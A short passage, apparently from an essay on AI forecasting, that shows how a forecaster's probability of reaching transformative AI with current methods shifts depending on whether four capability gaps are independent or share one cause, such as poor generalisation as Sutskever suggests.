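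A forecaster's p also depends on whether the four gaps share a cause. Suppose she gives each gap a 20% chance of blocking TAI, meaning that TAI needs the ability and current methods can't supply it. If the gaps are independent, her p is the chance that none of them blocks TAI, which is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If they all come from the same weakness, so that either all of them block TAI or none does, her p is 80%. Sutskever's view is closer to the second case, since he traces much of what is wrong with today's models to poor generalisation. If he is right, there are fewer separate obstacles than gaps, and one discovery might fix most of them.
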